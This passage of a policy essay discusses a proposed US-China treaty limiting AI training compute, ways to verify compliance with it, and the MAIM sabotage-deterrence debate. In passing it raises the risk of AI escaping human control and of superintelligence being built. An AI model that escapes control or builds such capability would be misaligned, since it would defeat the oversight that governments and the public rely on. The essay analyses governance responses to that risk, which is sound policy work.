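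The main limit is on the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model. Governments would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitor those above 10²². DeepSeek-R1, a leading Chinese model of early 2025, took about four times the 10²⁴ limit. Scher and colleagues chose a cautious figure because nobody knows how large a run must be to be dangerous. MIRI's *Summary* adds a limit of 10²³ operations on further training of existing models.

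Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to move to a monitored site. By a rough calculation, a hidden cluster of that size would have to run continuously for two to four years to reach the main limit of 10²⁴, but could pass 10²² in a week or two.

The coalition would also restrict research. Scher and colleagues estimate that, as methods improve, the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold each year. After two years, a training run at the ceiling could therefore match one nine times as large today. IFP thinks training efficiency may be improving at least tenfold a year, which would raise the two-year figure to at least a hundred times. The title of a MIRI post from December 2025 suggests that the catch-up rate could be as high as sixtyfold. At any of these rates, a limit on computing alone would not be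 effective for long. Scher and colleagues admit that banning research is normally a bad idea, and hope to keep the ban narrow enough to allow uses such as medical diagnosis and self-driving cars.

They also acknowledge other drawbacks. The world would go without some beneficial AI, and industry and financial markets would lose money. Inspections might expose secrets, and governments could misuse the power to track chips and researchers. The United States would give up its technological lead.

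That lead is one of the few things Washington has to trade, but it may be small. Scher and colleagues thought an American pause would give the nearest Chinese company about six months to catch up, and IFP puts the American lead at about eight months. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that the best Chinese model with downloadable weights was only about three months behind in early December. But a short lead also means Washington has less to lose from a joint halt.

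IFP would have the United States lengthen its lead first, through tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment and better protection against theft. It estimates that this could extend the lead to more than two years in the best case, giving the United States more time and leverage. But China would see these preparations for a deal as another attempt to hold it back. BigGo Finance reports that Washington tightened its limits on AI chip exports just before the Shenzhen meeting.

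The obvious trade is for Washington to relax those export controls in return for Chinese safety commitments. The Carnegie Endowment wants Washington to reject it, and considers a grand bargain neither realistic nor desirable. MacCarthy and Schonander also want to exclude export controls from the dialogue and limit it to exchanging technical practices. They could be right about the next few meetings. Exchanging good practices can reduce accidents, but it does not give either government a reason to stop racing.

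MIRI suggests that governments adopt its treaty in stages. In the first, the two countries would begin tracking their own chips and promise not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure. In the second, they would set up secure channels between senior officials and warn each other before major training runs. They would negotiate limits only later. The September incident channel resembles part of the second stage, although the two governments have not announced most of the first.

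Some of the draft may already need revision. Scher and colleagues wanted governments to stop before anyone had trained an AI that could do much of the work of AI research. If such systems already exist, governments would have to control their use as well as the training of new ones, which would require more intrusive monitoring. According to Nolan, Anthropic announced in June 2026 that its models were writing the large majority of the code it adds to its own software. Writing code is only part of research, but AI is much closer to doing much of that work than it was when MIRI published the draft.

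### Checking that the other side complies

Under the draft, inspectors would find the chips, check what people use them for, and make sure nobody is doing forbidden research. Intelligence agencies would be most important for finding the chips, especially those in undeclared data centres. The draft commits the United States and China to looking for chips independently, so neither would have to rely on an international body's findings.

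It is harder to know what a declared data centre is doing. Under the draft, inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the chips, and any run above 10²² operations would need approval from both American and Chinese inspectors on site. IFP describes several methods that might reveal less:

- meters that infer the type of work from signals such as power use
- secure mechanisms inside chips that confirm limited facts about their use
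- automatic repetition of a small sample of the computations to see whether the results match
- a trusted AI that inspects secret data, reports only whether the other side broke the agreement, and then erases its memory

None of these is ready. IFP estimates that, even on an optimistic count, barely 50 people in the world work on technical verification. Without better tools, governments that wanted a reliable agreement would probably have to use large-scale inspections or shut data centres down. It would then be very hard to limit dangerous work without also stopping useful work.

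Agencies can do practical work before their governments agree on anything. IFP proposes that CAISI and industry build and test prototypes together, and that intelligence agencies try to defeat them. It also proposes a programme at the Pentagon's research agency, which ran Project Vela in the 1960s to detect Soviet nuclear tests. An official who doubts that China would sign an agreement can still support the work, since it would also help to catch smuggled chips.

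The research ban would be the hardest part to check, because people can develop ideas without a data centre. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, so governments could interview them. Governments could also protect whistleblowers and watch for unexplained new methods in permitted training runs. These measures would heavily burden a free society, and a determined government might still hide a small team.

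Agencies can fail at verification by missing a violation or by seeing one that isn't there. An AI agreement would need to give outside scientists, including some from the rival country, access to the agencies' data to avoid a repeat of the secret earthquake estimate that hampered the test ban talks. Agencies would resist this because the data would reveal how they collect it.

### Responding to cheating

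The draft gives a government five days to answer an inquiry about a suspected violation. If the answer is unsatisfactory, the coalition could demand more monitoring, take away chips or impose sanctions. As a last resort, members could use narrow cyber or military attacks to stop a project trying to build superintelligence. A country that wanted to leave the agreement would have to give a year's notice, during which the others could make sure it did not keep the means to build superintelligence.

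The United States and China would initially be the only members of the executive council, which approves challenge inspections. According to MIRI's summary of the draft, the council works by unanimous consensus, so either country could apparently block an inspection of itself, much as the Soviet Union could have used its veto under the proposals it made in 1946. Holding either country to the agreement would therefore depend on the other's own intelligence and willingness to act.

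In March 2025, AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang proposed relying on that willingness more directly. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. It closely resembles Barnett and Scher's Threat of Sabotage scenario. Delaney's *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* explains that the sabotage could be cyberattacks on data centres or physical strikes on computing and energy supplies. If every state expects such sabotage, none should try to develop superintelligence alone.

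In the game, a threat of sabotage works by lowering a lone racer's chance of getting the payoff of 10. It can work even if the rival doesn't believe that AI could escape control, which is an advantage if Beijing or Washington remains unconvinced.

*Refining MAIM* (2025), a single-author MIRI essay that does not claim to speak for the whole institute, tests the proposal against seven conditions for successful deterrence. Three of the conditions concern the red line. The deterring country must be able to state it clearly and see when a rival crosses it, and the rival must be unable to do the forbidden thing without crossing it. Hendrycks has suggested a red line at thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research, which he expects would take months to produce superintelligence. The essay argues that this could happen faster, that automation increases gradually with no obvious moment to object,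 and that even developers, who know more than a foreign spy would, can't reliably predict what their next model will be able to do.

The threatening state must also be able and willing to carry out the threat. Sabotage might only delay a project, since developers can go back to an earlier copy of a model. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. In the exercises reported in the essay, the two countries often sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed both but never stopped either. A missile strike would do more damage, but a government might not dare to order one.

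The last two conditions are that the threatened loss must outweigh the prize, and that the rival's leaders must respond to the prospect of loss. The threat of delay alone is unlikely to deter a government that thinks it is competing for permanent dominance. The threat might then have to extend to targets unrelated to AI, which would make war more likely. So much uncertainty might make leaders cautious, or it might lead them to assume the worst and strike first.

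Hendrycks and his colleague Adam Khoja answered their critics that September in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025). They argued that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned a lead in AI into an insurmountable advantage. If so, governments will threaten sabotage whether or not anyone recommends it, and agencies should at least make the threats less likely to start a war. This is a good reason to discuss red lines with Beijing, but it does not answer the objection that sabotage may not work.

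The two plans are more alike than their authors' disagreement suggests. The last resort in MIRI's draft is the same kind of attack, and the essay on MAIM recommends moving the red line back to large concentrations of chips, which the draft would monitor. The main difference is how much each side would know before it acted. Under MAIM, a government would rely mostly on its own spies until threats forced the rival to allow inspections. Under the draft, it would also have inspectors, declared sites and five days to ask for an explanation, so it would be less likely to attack a data centre by mistake.
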